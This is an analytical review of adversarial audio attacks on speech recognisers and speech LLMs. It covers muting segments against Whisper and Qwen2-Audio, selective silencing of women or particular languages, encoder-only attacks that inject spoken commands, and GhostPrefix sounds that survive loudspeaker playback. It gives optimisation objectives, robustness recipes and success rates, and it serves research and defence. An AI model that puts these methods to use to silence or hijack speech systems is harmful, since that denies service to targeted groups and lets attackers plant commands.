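Mintlify's *decoding options* lists the ban and time stamps as active by default in Whisper. A default installation can therefore return an empty transcript.

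The high muted shares on Whisper depend on this detail, because Raina and colleagues tested with time stamps on. If they had tested with time stamps off, as in training, and kept the other defaults, the muted share would have been 0% for every segment. The ban does not affect training, which uses the model's raw probabilities. Turning off the ban for the test would not have helped in this copy of the code, because an empty output without a time stamp has a length of zero, and the default ranking would divide by that length and stop with an error.

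Hugging Face's version has the same ban, as the forum thread *When using Whisper, pipeline notifies that generation_config default values have been modified* shows for the multilingual models. The English-only settings in Hugging Face's *generation config* also turn timestamps off by default, so the first free position must hold text unless the user requests timestamps. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, has a setting with the same name and description.

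Two services that run the same Whisper model can respond differently to the same sound. A subtitling service needs timestamps and may return nothing, while a service that needs only plain text may have to output at least one token.

In the worked example, that one token would be enough to recover the transcript. Banning the end token raises the first word's probability from 0.20 to 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, and greedy search then writes the remaining words with probability 0.95 each. If the model still stopped after one token on a real segment, that token could be a full stop, because Whisper's default list of forbidden symbols leaves out common punctuation. A scorer that strips punctuation would then count the output as empty.

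### Retries and the silence check

Whisper's software checks each output and may decode the same 30-second window again. In My Interview Practice's copy of the transcription code, the first attempt uses a temperature of 0, and later attempts use 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The newer function signature on Mintlify has the same temperatures and thresholds. The table applies the checks to a muted output whose end token has a probability of 0.70 and whose time stamp has a probability close to 1.

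| Check | Condition | Muted output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | retry if the compression ratio is above 2.4 | 0 | no retry |
| Confidence | retry if the average log-probability is below −1.0 | −0.18 | no retry |
| Silence | skip the window if the no-speech probability is above 0.6, unless the average log-probability is above −1.0 | −0.18 | no skip |

The software's checks for bad text accept an empty transcript as a confident one. The compression ratio compares the length of the text with its length after compression, so repetitive text has a high ratio, but an empty text has nothing to repeat. The confidence check counts the end token, so it divides the log probability of −0.36 by 2. A muted output passes this check unless the combined probability of its time stamp and end token is below e⁻², or about 0.14.

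The silence rule also weakens the evidence that Raina and colleagues drew from Whisper's speech detector, which never returned "no speech" for an attacked recording. The software cannot return "no speech" when the average log-probability is above −1.0, however high the no-speech probability is, so it would never give that label to a confident empty output. The finding is meaningful only if they looked at the no-speech probability itself, and they do not say whether they did.

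Retries can turn a failed attack into a successful one. If a segment fails to mute the model but makes its text repetitive or improbable, the software decodes the window again with sampling. Each retry may draw the end token, and the loop stops at the first output that passes the checks. In the copied code, a no-speech probability above 0.6 cancels every retry. A later correction, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, limits this exception to outputs that failed the confidence check, so the software now retries repetitive text. The published results don't separate first attempts from later ones, so it is unknown how often a retry produces no text.

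After an empty output, the software moves forward by the full length of the window and does not return to the speech it missed. It normally gives the decoder the previous window's text as context, but an empty window has no text to give. The decoder therefore starts the next window as if it were the beginning of the file, and the attack does not affect later windows through the text context.

### Sampling and temperature

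Sampling matters more for speech LLMs, since many of them use it by default to vary their answers. Ma and colleagues switched it off, so the shares of muted inputs they report don't show how reliably the segments would work in a system that samples. With greedy search, an end token with a probability of 0.55 counts as a complete success, just as one with 0.99 does. Sampling at temperature 1 would let text through in 45% of runs at 0.55 and 1% at 0.99.

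Chen and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on a different attack, in which hidden sound makes Voxtral-Mini write the attacker's chosen response. Lowering the temperature from the default of 0.7 slightly helped the attack. Raising it made the attack less reliable, especially when the goal was to misuse a tool, which requires output in an exact format. For the other goals, the success rate was still above 60% at a temperature of 1.3.

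Muting could survive sampling better than an attack that forces a specific response, because it requires the model to draw only one particular token. At temperature 1, a 20-token response appears in full 36% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.95, while an end token with the same probability mutes the model 95% of the time. This comparison assumes that the muting segment raises the end token's probability to 0.95, which neither greedy decoding results nor the published training objectives guarantee.

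Drawing several outputs and keeping the best one would make muting less likely. When Whisper's command-line program retries, it draws five outputs and, according to the decoding code from My Interview Practice, ranks them by the same length-normalised score as in beam search. In the example, a transcript always scores higher than an empty output, so at temperature 1 the program would return nothing only if all five outputs were empty, which has a probability of 0.70⁵, or 17%. The Python function draws one output by default, so its probability of returning nothing stays at 70%.

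## Which speech, languages and tasks are silenced

Even with the same model and decoding method, the share of recordings muted depends on the recordings themselves and on the task the user requests. Raina and colleagues and Ma and colleagues trained their general muting segments only on English audiobook recordings and transcription requests. Their training objective did not reward muting German speech or translation requests, so any success on those is a by-product.

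### Talks, broadcasts and crowd-sourced recordings

The audiobook recordings in the training set come from only 91 speakers. Raina and colleagues tested the same Whisper segments on TED talks, BBC television programmes and the Artie Bias set, part of Mozilla's crowd-sourced Common Voice collection. All of this speech is English. The table gives the share of speech muted in each set.

| Model | Audiobooks | Talks | Broadcasts | Crowd-sourced |
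|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| tiny | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| base.en | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| base | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| small.en | 98.6% | 93.1% | 98.3% | 92.4% |
| small | 98.7% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| medium.en | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| medium | 97.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

The attack works nearly as well on other kinds of speech as on audiobooks. The segment muted at least 92.4% of the new recordings in each of the 24 comparisons, and in nine of them it muted a larger share of the new recordings than of the audiobooks.

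The few larger drops are hard to explain. Recording length does not explain them. Long audiobook recordings tended to escape muting, but on small.en the attack muted slightly fewer of the crowd-sourced recordings (8.6 words on average) than of the talks (24.4 words). On the multilingual small model, it muted 99.5% of the talks and only 93.5% of the broadcasts (8.9 words). Poor recognition does not explain the drops either. All eight models make the most errors on the broadcasts, with word error rates from 12.3% to 29.5%, yet only the multilingual small model's muted share fell by more than two points there.

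Each row also describes only one segment. A second segment for small.en, trained from a different random start, might fail on different recordings, so the table can't show whether the failures are due to the model or to the particular segment.

Adversarial segments can also be learned from speech other than audiobooks. Wong and Shen learned theirs from TED talks and silenced most other talks with them, but did not test them on any other kind of recording.

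Ma and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Qwen2-Audio. With the transcription prompt, their segment muted between 96.7% and 99.2% of the talks, broadcasts and crowd-sourced recordings. Neither group varied one property of the recordings at a time, though Raina and colleagues suggest doing so for the speaker's distance from the microphone, the background noise and the recording conditions.

### Qwen2-Audio in five languages

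To test other languages, Ma and colleagues placed the 3.2-second segment before recordings in five languages and gave Qwen2-Audio three different instructions. The recordings came from FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences read aloud in 102 languages, so differences between languages do not come from the subject matter. The durations below are the average recording length in each test set.

| Speech | Average duration | Muted, transcribe | Muted, translate into French | Muted, name the speaker's gender |
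|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.0 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| French | 10.1 s | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| German | 13.0 s | 74.0% | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Japanese | 13.3 s | 93.7% | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Chinese | 11.8 s | 98.4% | 99.8% | 77.9% |

A segment that had preceded only English speech in training silenced almost all of the Chinese recordings when the user asked for a transcript. German was the exception, with a quarter of the recordings still producing text, and another 15% did so when the user asked for a French translation. Recording length doesn't explain the exception. The German recordings are longer than the English ones, but the Japanese recordings are just as long and were mostly silenced. Distance from English doesn't explain it either, since German is the closest relative of English in the table. Ma and colleagues note the exception without explaining it.

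None of the three prompts tested is consistently safer than the others. For example, asking for the speaker's gender instead of a transcript raised the muted share by nine points on German but lowered it by about 20 points on Chinese.

When muting failed with the gender prompt on Chinese speech, the outputs averaged about two words, so Qwen2-Audio was probably answering the question. When it failed with the transcription prompt on German speech, they averaged about 17 words, a large part of a typical FLEURS sentence. With the translation prompt on Chinese speech, muting failed on only two of the 945 recordings, but the average output length over the whole set was 1.9, so those two outputs must have averaged roughly 900 words or characters. The model was presumably repeating itself until it reached a length limit.

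In Ma and colleagues' results, the attack mutes 85.2% of the English talk recordings with the gender prompt, so the model still answers on about one in seven. Their statement that the attack still succeeds on over 97% of the English test sets when the prompt changes is therefore true for the English part of FLEURS but not for the talks. The abstract's claim that such attacks are universal needs a qualification even for English.

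It is unclear why the gender question would help the model resist. The question has only a few plausible answers, so the first word of the answer may be more probable than the first word of a transcript, making the model less likely to choose the end token instead. But by the same reasoning, the muted share should have fallen on German, and it rose. The sounds that redirect Qwen2-Audio to another task, instead of silencing it, also kept working when the prompt changed.

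### Whisper when it translates

Raina and colleagues took the segments they had learned for transcribing English with Whisper's multilingual models and tested them on translation into English from four languages, again with FLEURS recordings:

| Model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
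| medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

The change has little effect on the tiny model, but for the medium model the muted share falls from 97.8% on English audiobooks to between 10.5% and 50.7%. An attacker therefore could not rely on this segment to get foreign-language videos past a filter that translates them with Whisper medium.

Raina and colleagues conclude from these figures that larger models are harder to silence, and that models are harder to silence on languages further from English. The medium model was clearly harder to silence than the tiny one, but the trend is irregular between them, since the small model was much easier to silence on Korean than the smaller base model. The language trend comes mainly from the base model. The small model was easiest to silence on Korean, and the medium model was harder to silence on French than on Korean.

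The language of the speech, the starting token that names the language and the starting token that names the task also all changed at once. Raina and colleagues do not report muted shares for plain transcription of the same French or Korean recordings, so the drop might have little to do with translation. Whisper's encoder does not receive the starting tokens, so its output for an attacked French recording is the same whether the user wants a transcript or a translation. If the muted shares differed between the two tasks, the cause would have to be in the decoder.

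When the attack failed to mute the model, it could still shorten the translation. On French speech, the medium model's non-empty outputs averaged about 15 words, while the reference translations average 25.3. On Russian speech, the averages were about 18 and 19.3 words, so the segment seems to have removed little. These comparisons are rough because they use the reference translations rather than the model's own translations without the attack.

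### A sound that means "end" in every language?

The learned segment mutes Whisper medium on about one French recording in ten. Raina and colleagues take the high muted shares on talks, broadcasts and crowd-sourced recordings as a sign that the segment truly represents the end token in sound. But those tests all kept the language and the task the same, and a sound that meant "end" ought to stop the model before a French sentence as well as before an English one.

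The drop on Whisper might occur because the segment is specific to English, since Whisper's decoder always had the English language token in front of it during training. That explanation does not fit Qwen2-Audio, which was easier to silence on Chinese than on German with the same English prompt.

The results fit better with an account in which the end token competes with the tokens that could begin the text. The segment raises the end token's score, while the speech, the language and the instruction determine how high the competing tokens score. The optimiser trained the segment on English read aloud, and there the end token nearly always scores highest. Elsewhere its lead shrinks or disappears, in a pattern that depends on the model. This account is compatible with almost any set of percentages, so it needs its own test. One could train a segment for Whisper medium on several languages and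 on both tasks. If it then muted French translation about as often as English transcription, the current drops in muting would reflect narrow training. If it still did not, the language or the task would limit what any single sound can do.

The language token is a more practical uncertainty, because Raina and colleagues set it in advance, while many users let Whisper detect the language from the audio. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj attacked that detection by adding noise 45 decibels below the speech, so that Whisper medium would identify the wrong language. For languages with little training data, the output became mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the false one. The word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and to 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian, which are better represented in Whisper's training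 data. A single noise meant to make the model predict Serbian also largely worked across recordings and source languages.

A muting segment plays before the speech, in the same window that Whisper uses to detect the language, so it might also change the language token and, as a result, the token probabilities at the next step. Neither muting study tested this, and neither included a language as poorly represented in the training data as Armenian.

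### Muting only some speakers

The selective segments that Ma and colleagues trained for Qwen2-Audio should silence only recordings with a chosen attribute, so their objective has two cases. For each training recording x, the desired output is

- t(x) = the end token alone, if x has the attribute;
- t(x) = the transcript of x followed by the end token, if it does not.

The attacker then looks for the segment a that does the following over all training recordings:

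maximise over a: Σⱼ log P(t(xⱼ) | a ⊕ xⱼ, prompt).

For a recording in the first case, this is the ordinary muting objective. In the second case, the log-probability is summed over every token of the transcript, so a segment scores lower whenever it disrupts a word. The same segment plays before every speaker, so the attacker does not need to know who will speak. Whether the model produces no text depends on how it processes the voice that follows.

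Ma and colleagues tried this with the speaker's gender, using LibriSpeech audiobooks, and with three languages, using FLEURS. The table shows error rates before and after the attack for the speech that the segment was not meant to silence. These are word error rates, except for Chinese, where they are character error rates. None of these segments had an amplitude limit.

| To be silenced | To be spared | Muted, target | Muted, spared | Error rate of spared speech |
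|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2% | 14.7% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 0.3% | 4.5% → 6.6% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 0.0% | 10.3% → 12.6% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 2.6% | 5.6% → 19.0% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 0.0% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 0.0% | 5.6% → 14.9% |

Given 1,000 recordings by women and 1,000 by men, the segment aimed at women would mute 922 of the women's recordings and 147 of the men's, so about 86% of the muted recordings would be women's. The segment aimed at men would mute 712 of the men's recordings and only three of the women's.

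In both experiments, most of the mistakes concern men. Qwen2-Audio may be mistaking some men for women, in which case the segment meant to silence women would mute them and the segment meant to silence men would not. When asked for the speaker's gender, the model is right on 92.7% of these recordings. If nearly all of its errors concerned men and the two groups were the same size, it would misjudge about 14.6% of the men's recordings, close to the 14.7% that were wrongly silenced. The match could be a coincidence, since Ma and colleagues do not break the accuracy down by gender, and misjudged men would account for only about half of the men that the other segment failed to mute.

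They do offer more direct evidence that the model's own estimate of gender matters. They compared the length of each output with the probability that Qwen2-Audio assigned to "male" when asked about the speaker. With the segment aimed at women, outputs were longer for recordings the model rated more likely to be male, and they report a similar link for the segment aimed at men. But I would expect such a link from any selective attack that works, because the model's estimate mostly agrees with the speaker's actual gender. A stronger test would check whether, among men alone, the model is more likely to stop transcribing those it tends to take for women.

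The test set also has only 90 speakers, so a few men whose recordings the model always gets wrong could account for most of the 14.7%.

### Languages, and the cost of a quiet segment

Segments that target one language almost never silence speech in another, but they can make its transcripts less accurate. When the target was Chinese, Qwen2-Audio still produced text for every English recording, but the word error rate on English rose from 5.6% to 14.9%, mostly because the model output wrong words. When the target was women's speech, nearly all the extra errors on men's speech were missing words, as one would expect if the model either transcribed a man's recording normally or produced no text for it.

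Ma and colleagues suggest that English and Chinese are easier to separate than English and French because they differ more. The muted shares for Chinese (92.6%) and French (62.1%) fit this explanation. The results for the two segments aimed at English do not, since both muted 85.4% of English, whether they were meant to spare Chinese or French. Chinese may instead be easier to silence than French, as it was for the general segment with the same prompt.

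The share of muted recordings also understates the damage to French. Deletions came to 73.9% of the French words, so the muted recordings contained at most 73.9% of the words. Since the overall word error rate was 89.7%, the recordings with some output had an error rate of at least 60%.

In the volume tests, an amplitude limit of 0.02 weakened the language segments much more than the gender segments. When French is to be spared, for example, the limit reduces the share of English recordings muted from 85.4% to 21.6%. With the limit, no language segment muted any recording in the language it was meant to spare, so the only errors were failures to mute the other languages. The quiet segments may be weaker than necessary because Ma and colleagues trained them for only 40 passes, at the reduced learning rate.

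When the attack fails to silence a recording, the model may still transcribe it badly. The quiet segment aimed at Chinese left 36.3% of the Chinese outputs non-empty, but the character error rate over the whole set was 102.8%. A muted recording scores exactly 100%, so the non-empty outputs must have averaged more than 102.8%. The published insertion, deletion and substitution rates add up to 112.9%, so one of the figures is wrong, but with either total the non-empty outputs averaged above 100%.

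### How an average can hide the harm

Ma and colleagues warn that an attacker could use selective muting to deny a service to one group of people. For example, a call centre might transcribe what callers say after a recorded greeting. An attacker who could insert an audio segment at the end of that greeting could make the system ignore women, or speakers of a particular language, without altering the model or knowing who will call. The people affected would see only that the system had not responded, which also happens for ordinary reasons.

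An attack that silences one language may barely change the overall error rate. Suppose that a service handles mostly Chinese speech, with English making up 2% of the words and characters, and that an attacker uses the segment that silences English. If Chinese has the error rates in the table and the English error rate rises from 5.6% to 92.6%, English speakers lose almost everything they said, but the overall rate only rises from 9.8% to 11.9%. An operator could easily attribute that to a week of noisier audio. If English also made up 2% of the recordings, fewer than 2% of all outputs would be empty, which may not stand out because some recordings contain no speech anyway.

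The adversarial segment that targets men's speech gives a word error rate of 73.2% for men and 6.6% for women. If each group contributes half of the words, the overall rate is about 40%, which is high enough to notice but wrongly suggests that the recogniser works badly for everyone.

An operator who knows which groups to compare could expose both cases by reporting the muted share and the error rate separately for each group. Ma and colleagues tried only gender and language, but an attacker might choose accent or age. Even the general segments may affect some speakers more than others. The Whisper segments failed to mute up to 7.6% of the recordings in Artie Bias, a dataset designed to detect demographic bias in speech recognition, but Raina and colleagues give only the totals and don't report who the speakers were.

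## Other models and playback through the air

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can compute gradients through the target's weights and insert the segment into the audio file that the model receives. But a commercial service may keep its weights secret. In a live conversation, there is no file to edit, so the attacker has to play the segment through a loudspeaker in the room.

### One model's segment on another model

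An attacker who lacks the target's weights can learn a segment on a public model and hope it also works on the target. Raina and colleagues tried this with the multilingual Whisper models. They tested the segment learned on tiny against base, small and medium, and the segment learned on medium against tiny, base and small. The muted share was 0.0% in all six tests.

The segments did not even shorten the transcripts, which averaged 17.3 words for the small model and 17.8 or 17.9 words for the others, the same as without an attack. The segment that made the medium model produce no text on 97.8% of recordings had no measurable effect on the tiny model.

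Wong and Shen found the same with tiny.en and small.en, using TED talks and an amplitude limit of 0.005. Neither model's segment muted the other model on any recording, and word error rates stayed within two points of normal. They also tested whether segments trained with their partial-suppression objective would transfer better, but their success rate was also 0%.

OpenAI built these Whisper models to one design and trained the multilingual ones on the same recordings. If a segment doesn't transfer from Whisper tiny to Whisper base, it will probably not work on a commercial recogniser that the attacker knows nothing about. Ma and colleagues report transfer for Qwen2-Audio to new datasets, languages and tasks, but not to a second model. A company's private copy of Whisper, trained further on its own recordings, may be an easier target because its weights may still be close to the public ones,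 but none of the muting studies tests one.

The unchanged transcripts also make it harder to find a muting segment by trial and error. An attacker who can only send audio to a service and read the text could alter a segment at random and keep the changes that shorten the transcript. But if segments that fail to mute the model leave the transcript at full length, the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. A service that returns a confidence score for each word would give the attacker more information. Raina and colleagues cite several attacks that use evolutionary search instead of gradients against older recognisers, but they do not try one for muting.

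### Training one segment on several models

An attacker who knows that the target is one of a few public models can learn one segment on all of them. Raina and colleagues do not write out their objective for this, but the natural extension of the ordinary one adds a sum over the models k:

maximise over a: Σₖ Σⱼ log Pₖ(y₁ = end token | a ⊕ xⱼ, y₀).

They used the English-only models and started the search either from random values or from a segment already learned for one model. The table shows the best of three attempts for each setting. A dash means they report no test.

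| Models used in training | Starting point | tiny.en | base.en | small.en | medium.en |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | random | 99.7% | about 0% | – | – |
| tiny.en, base.en | random | 99.4% | about 0% | – | – |
| tiny.en, base.en | base.en segment | 0% | 98.8% | – | – |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | random | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0% | – |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | small.en segment | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | – |
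| all four | random | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

One audio segment mutes both tiny.en and base.en, and another mutes both tiny.en and medium.en. A shared segment works about as well as one learned on a single model. The first segment, for example, mutes base.en on 99.1% of recordings, compared with 99.0% for the segment learned on base.en alone.

Training on tiny.en and base.en alone, from a random start, produced a segment that works only on tiny.en (second row). Adding small.en to the training produced one that works on both tiny.en and base.en, though not on small.en (fourth row). That segment would also have scored well on the two-model objective, so the two-model search missed a solution that exists. The zeros for small.en may be failures of the same kind, so they do not prove that no segment can silence small.en together with another model.

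As with single recordings, the logarithm gives a model that the segment fails to mute a large weight in the sum, so muting that model would lower the total considerably. But an optimiser that moves in small steps can get stuck where every small change makes the total worse. Both searches that started from a finished segment ended with one that still worked only on the model the starting segment was made for.

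Joint training helps an attacker who doesn't know which public model a platform runs. It does not help against a model with secret weights, because the attacker needs the weights of every model in the training set. Raina and colleagues do not report learning a segment on three models and testing it on a fourth, which would be the useful experiment for a secret model.

### The geometric argument

Raina and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why muting segments should rarely transfer. It concerns the vectors that a model uses to represent its tokens, and it runs as follows:

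1. At each step, Whisper's decoder produces a vector q. The score of token j is the inner product wⱼ · q, where wⱼ is the vector for that token, and greedy search picks the token with the highest score.
2. When the model hears the sound of token r, q should be close to w_r.
3. Tokens whose vectors point in similar directions should therefore have similar sounds.
4. A real word sounds the same whichever model is listening, so its position relative to other words should be about the same in every model.
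5. A sound that mutes two models can exist only if the end token, too, has a similar position among the words in both.

To measure position, they take the set D of tokens that begin with an English letter or a numeral. For a token r in model θ, ρ(r; θ) is the list of cosines between w_r and the vector of each token in D. (A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) The difference between two models is then

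s(r; θ₁, θ₂) = ‖ρ(r; θ₁) − ρ(r; θ₂)‖₂.

They expect a shared muting sound to exist if s for the end token is at most τ, a threshold they set at two standard deviations above the average of s over the tokens in D. They publish the averages and standard deviations but do not compare each pair with its threshold. The next table makes this comparison and adds the results of the audio experiments.

| Pair | s, end token | Threshold τ | Meets criterion | Result with audio |
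|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en, base.en | 12.13 | 6.30 | no | one segment mutes both |
| tiny.en, small.en | 13.29 | 7.73 | no | no shared segment found |
| tiny.en, medium.en | 9.14 | 5.94 | no | one segment mutes both |
| base.en, small.en | 19.72 | 9.47 | no | no shared segment found |
| base.en, medium.en | 6.65 | 7.16 | yes | no shared segment found |
| small.en, medium.en | 13.40 | 7.37 | no | no shared segment found |
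| tiny, base | 6.54 | 1.94 | no | tiny's segment fails on base |
| tiny, small | 4.57 | 7.90 | yes | tiny's segment fails on small |
| tiny, medium | 4.21 | 10.24 | yes | each segment fails on the other model |
| base, small | 9.67 | 7.89 | no | no test |
| base, medium | 9.41 | 11.51 | yes | medium's segment fails on base |
| small, medium | 3.52 | 6.17 | yes | medium's segment fails on small |

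The criterion fits these results poorly. Both pairs of models for which a shared segment exists fail it, and the pair tiny.en and base.en misses it by almost a factor of two. The only English-only pair that meets it is base.en and medium.en, but the segment trained on all four models silenced medium.en and not base.en. Among the multilingual models, five of the six unsuccessful tests were between models that meet the criterion.

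These mismatches do not all count equally against the argument, because its criterion is meant to predict whether any segment can mute both models in a pair. Many different segments can mute small, and many can mute medium. Testing medium's segment on small shows only whether that one segment mutes both. Another segment may well do so, but Raina and colleagues report no joint training on the multilingual models, so nobody knows. The result for tiny.en and base.en is more damaging. According to the argument, a shared sound requires similar positions, but here the positions differ and a shared sound still exists.

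Raina and colleagues conclude that the end token's position is far less consistent across models than a real word's. Their figures support this for the English-only models. But the end token's position differs less than the average real word's between tiny and small (4.57 against 5.46) and between tiny and medium (4.21 against 6.16).

The argument probably fails at its second and third premises. The decoder picks the end token whenever that token scores highest, even if q is far from the token's vector, so an optimiser only needs to find a sound that puts q somewhere in the region where this happens. As for the third premise, vectors that point in similar directions often belong to words with related meanings. In the published lists of nearest neighbours, "zoo" is close to "Z" and "iz", which do sound like it, but the neighbours of "boy" include "girl" and, in some models, "Cameraman" and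 "Justin". Raina and colleagues acknowledge that meaning plays a part.

The criterion also does not depend on the encoder. If OpenAI replaced Whisper small's encoder with a newly trained one and kept the same token vectors, s would stay the same, but the old muting segment would probably stop working.

The end token has no pronunciation, so nothing in training makes two models associate it with the same sounds. This explains why a segment learned on one model has no effect on another. An optimiser with access to both models might still find a segment that works on each.

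### Products that share an encoder

Many speech LLMs reuse a public speech encoder, so an attacker may have the encoder's weights. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but knows nothing about the language model behind it.

Their attack makes the encoder's output for any recording resemble its output for a chosen spoken command. They synthesise the command as speech, encode it once, and learn a single noise δ, with an amplitude limit of 0.02, that they mix into the recordings. The loss compares the two encodings position by position:

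loss = (1/L) · Σₜ (1 − cos(Aₜ, Bₜ)),

where Aₜ is the encoder's vector at position t for the recording with the noise, Bₜ is the vector for the synthesised command, and L is the number of positions. The language model plays no part in training, which makes each step 3.7 times faster and halves the memory required.

The tests on Qwen2-Audio used three commands and 1,000 recordings from each of three datasets. An attack counted as successful if the transcript matched the command exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Some alternative spellings of "Hey Qwen" were also accepted.

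| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style requests | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise never produced any of the commands. Ziv and colleagues argue that learned noise threatens every product built on the same encoder, but they attacked only Qwen2-Audio. They use "transfer" to mean success on new datasets. Supporting the wider claim would require learning the noise on a public encoder and testing it on several systems that use that encoder, including some whose developers have trained it further.

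It's also unclear how to turn this method into a muting attack. A spoken command gives the optimiser a target to match, and any language model trained on speech will treat the resulting vectors as those words. Muting requires vectors that make the language model stop, and these may be quite different for two language models that share an encoder, for the same reason that they differ between two Whisper models.

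An attacker could add noise that makes the encoder's vectors for speech resemble those for silence. This might mute a product that writes nothing when it receives a silent recording, which the attacker can check by sending one. But Zolkepli's tests showed that large Whisper models often write words when there is no speech, and a speech LLM might reply that it can't hear anything. The method also mixes noise into the whole recording, whereas a short prepended segment would have to change the encoder's vectors for speech that it doesn't overlap.

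### Noise that crosses between some recognisers

Attacks that only try to cause errors sometimes transfer to other models. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech in which the attacker listens to the first one to four seconds, uses a language model to predict the next words, and plays three seconds of noise computed from the overheard speech and the predicted words. (The "prefix" in that study is the speech the attacker overhears, not a sound the attacker adds.) A small network generates the noise, which is always 20 decibels below the speech. The researchers train the network with full access to one recogniser and test it, unchanged, on others.

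The models used were wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which build their transcripts frame by frame with CTC, and the small version of Whisper. The table gives the average word error rate over 12 combinations of listening time and delay.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error rate, clean speech | Error rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | about 2% | 11.3% |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | about 2% | 8.4% |
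| wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper small | about 4% | 4.4% |
| HuBERT | Whisper small | about 4% | 4.4% |

Noise made for one of the two CTC models substantially disrupts the other, with up to 19.1% errors, but has almost no effect on Whisper. A single fixed noise learned on wav2vec 2.0 shows the same pattern, with 8.5% errors on HuBERT and 4.6% on Whisper. Replacing the predicted words with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming speech did not make the noise more effective on Whisper either. The study therefore attributes the failure to Whisper's architecture.

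That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The researchers did not train their generator on Whisper itself, so they can't say how well it would work with full access to the model. Olivier and Raj did disrupt Whisper with quiet noise, 35 to 45 decibels below the speech, when they computed the noise on the model they were attacking.

The attack's success in transferring between CTC models gives little reason to expect muting to transfer. The two CTC models process raw audio and produce text in the same way, and the attack on them succeeds if it causes any error. The Whisper models have at least as much in common, yet muting segments don't transfer between them. Muting requires one particular token at one particular step, and *Hearing the Unspoken* cites Abdullah and colleagues (2022), who found that attacks aimed at a particular output are unlikely to transfer between speech recognisers.

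### GhostPrefix and the loudspeaker

An attacker who has the weights may still lack access to the audio file and have to play the segment aloud, which changes it. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, the walls add echoes, and the room adds noise. Sadasivan and colleagues report that their adversarial noise loses effectiveness when it is played and re-recorded.

Liu and colleagues designed GhostPrefix, a family of prepended sounds, to survive these changes. There are three types, none designed to mute the recogniser. A prompted prefix makes the recogniser write a phrase of the attacker's choice and then transcribe the speech as usual. A targeted prefix replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence. An untargeted prefix makes the transcript wrong without aiming for any particular output.

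GhostPrefix attacks 13 public recognisers, including six sizes and versions of Whisper. It uses a separate prefix for each combination of model and goal, 29 in all, each trained with full access to the model's weights. The paper leaves transfer to closed systems for future work, so the attack still requires access to the model, though it no longer requires an audio file.

When Liu and colleagues joined the prefixes to the recordings digitally, the prompted prefixes succeeded 97.6% of the time on average. They give an average of 93.4% for the targeted prefixes, although the eight rates they list average 94.4%. The prompted attack worked on CTC models as well as on the others, but they report no targeted results for CTC models. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that CTC models are hard to stop.

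The targeted attack is closely related to muting. Both make Whisper select the end token before it has transcribed the speaker's words, but the targeted attack first makes it write a chosen sentence. The targeted prefixes for Whisper lasted two seconds, or three for large-v3, with an amplitude limit of 0.05, whereas Raina and colleagues' muting segments used 0.64 seconds and a limit of 0.02. The targeted prefix succeeded 83.9% of the time on large-v3, which none of the muting studies has attacked.

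For playback, Liu and colleagues changed the training so that the prefix meets a different random distortion at each step:

minimise over a: E over t, x of loss(f(t(a) ⊕ x), desired output),

where f is the recogniser and t is a random chain of four distortions:

- up to two seconds of silence before the prefix and up to two seconds after it
- the echo of a real place, chosen from 271 measured ones
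- a filter that removes low frequencies, up to a cut-off between 1 and 1,000 Hz, and high frequencies, from a cut-off between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz
- random noise 20 to 25 decibels below the prefix

They also started the search from a phone notification or a car horn and kept the result close to the original, so that people nearby would mistake it for an everyday sound.

They tested three of the 13 models this way: Whisper base, Whisper large-v3-turbo and the 300-million-parameter version of Meta's OmniASR-LLM, which joins a speech encoder to a Transformer decoder. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with a dash where they report no result.

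| Place | Average noise | Model | Phrase added | Transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42 dB | Whisper base | 92% | 90% |
| Office | 42 dB | Whisper turbo | 91% | – |
| Office | 42 dB | OmniASR-LLM | 95% | 96.7% |
| Apartment | 60 dB | Whisper base | 90% | 85% |
| Apartment | 60 dB | Whisper turbo | 84% | – |
| Apartment | 60 dB | OmniASR-LLM | 92% | 91.7% |
| Car, engine off | 46 dB | Whisper base | 97% | – |
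| Car, engine off | 46 dB | OmniASR-LLM | 100% | 96.7% |
| Car, idling | 50 dB | Whisper base | 100% | – |
| Car, idling | 50 dB | OmniASR-LLM | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Car at 40–50 mph | 66 dB | Whisper base | 83.3% | – |
| Car at 40–50 mph | 66 dB | OmniASR-LLM | 76.7% | 73.3% |

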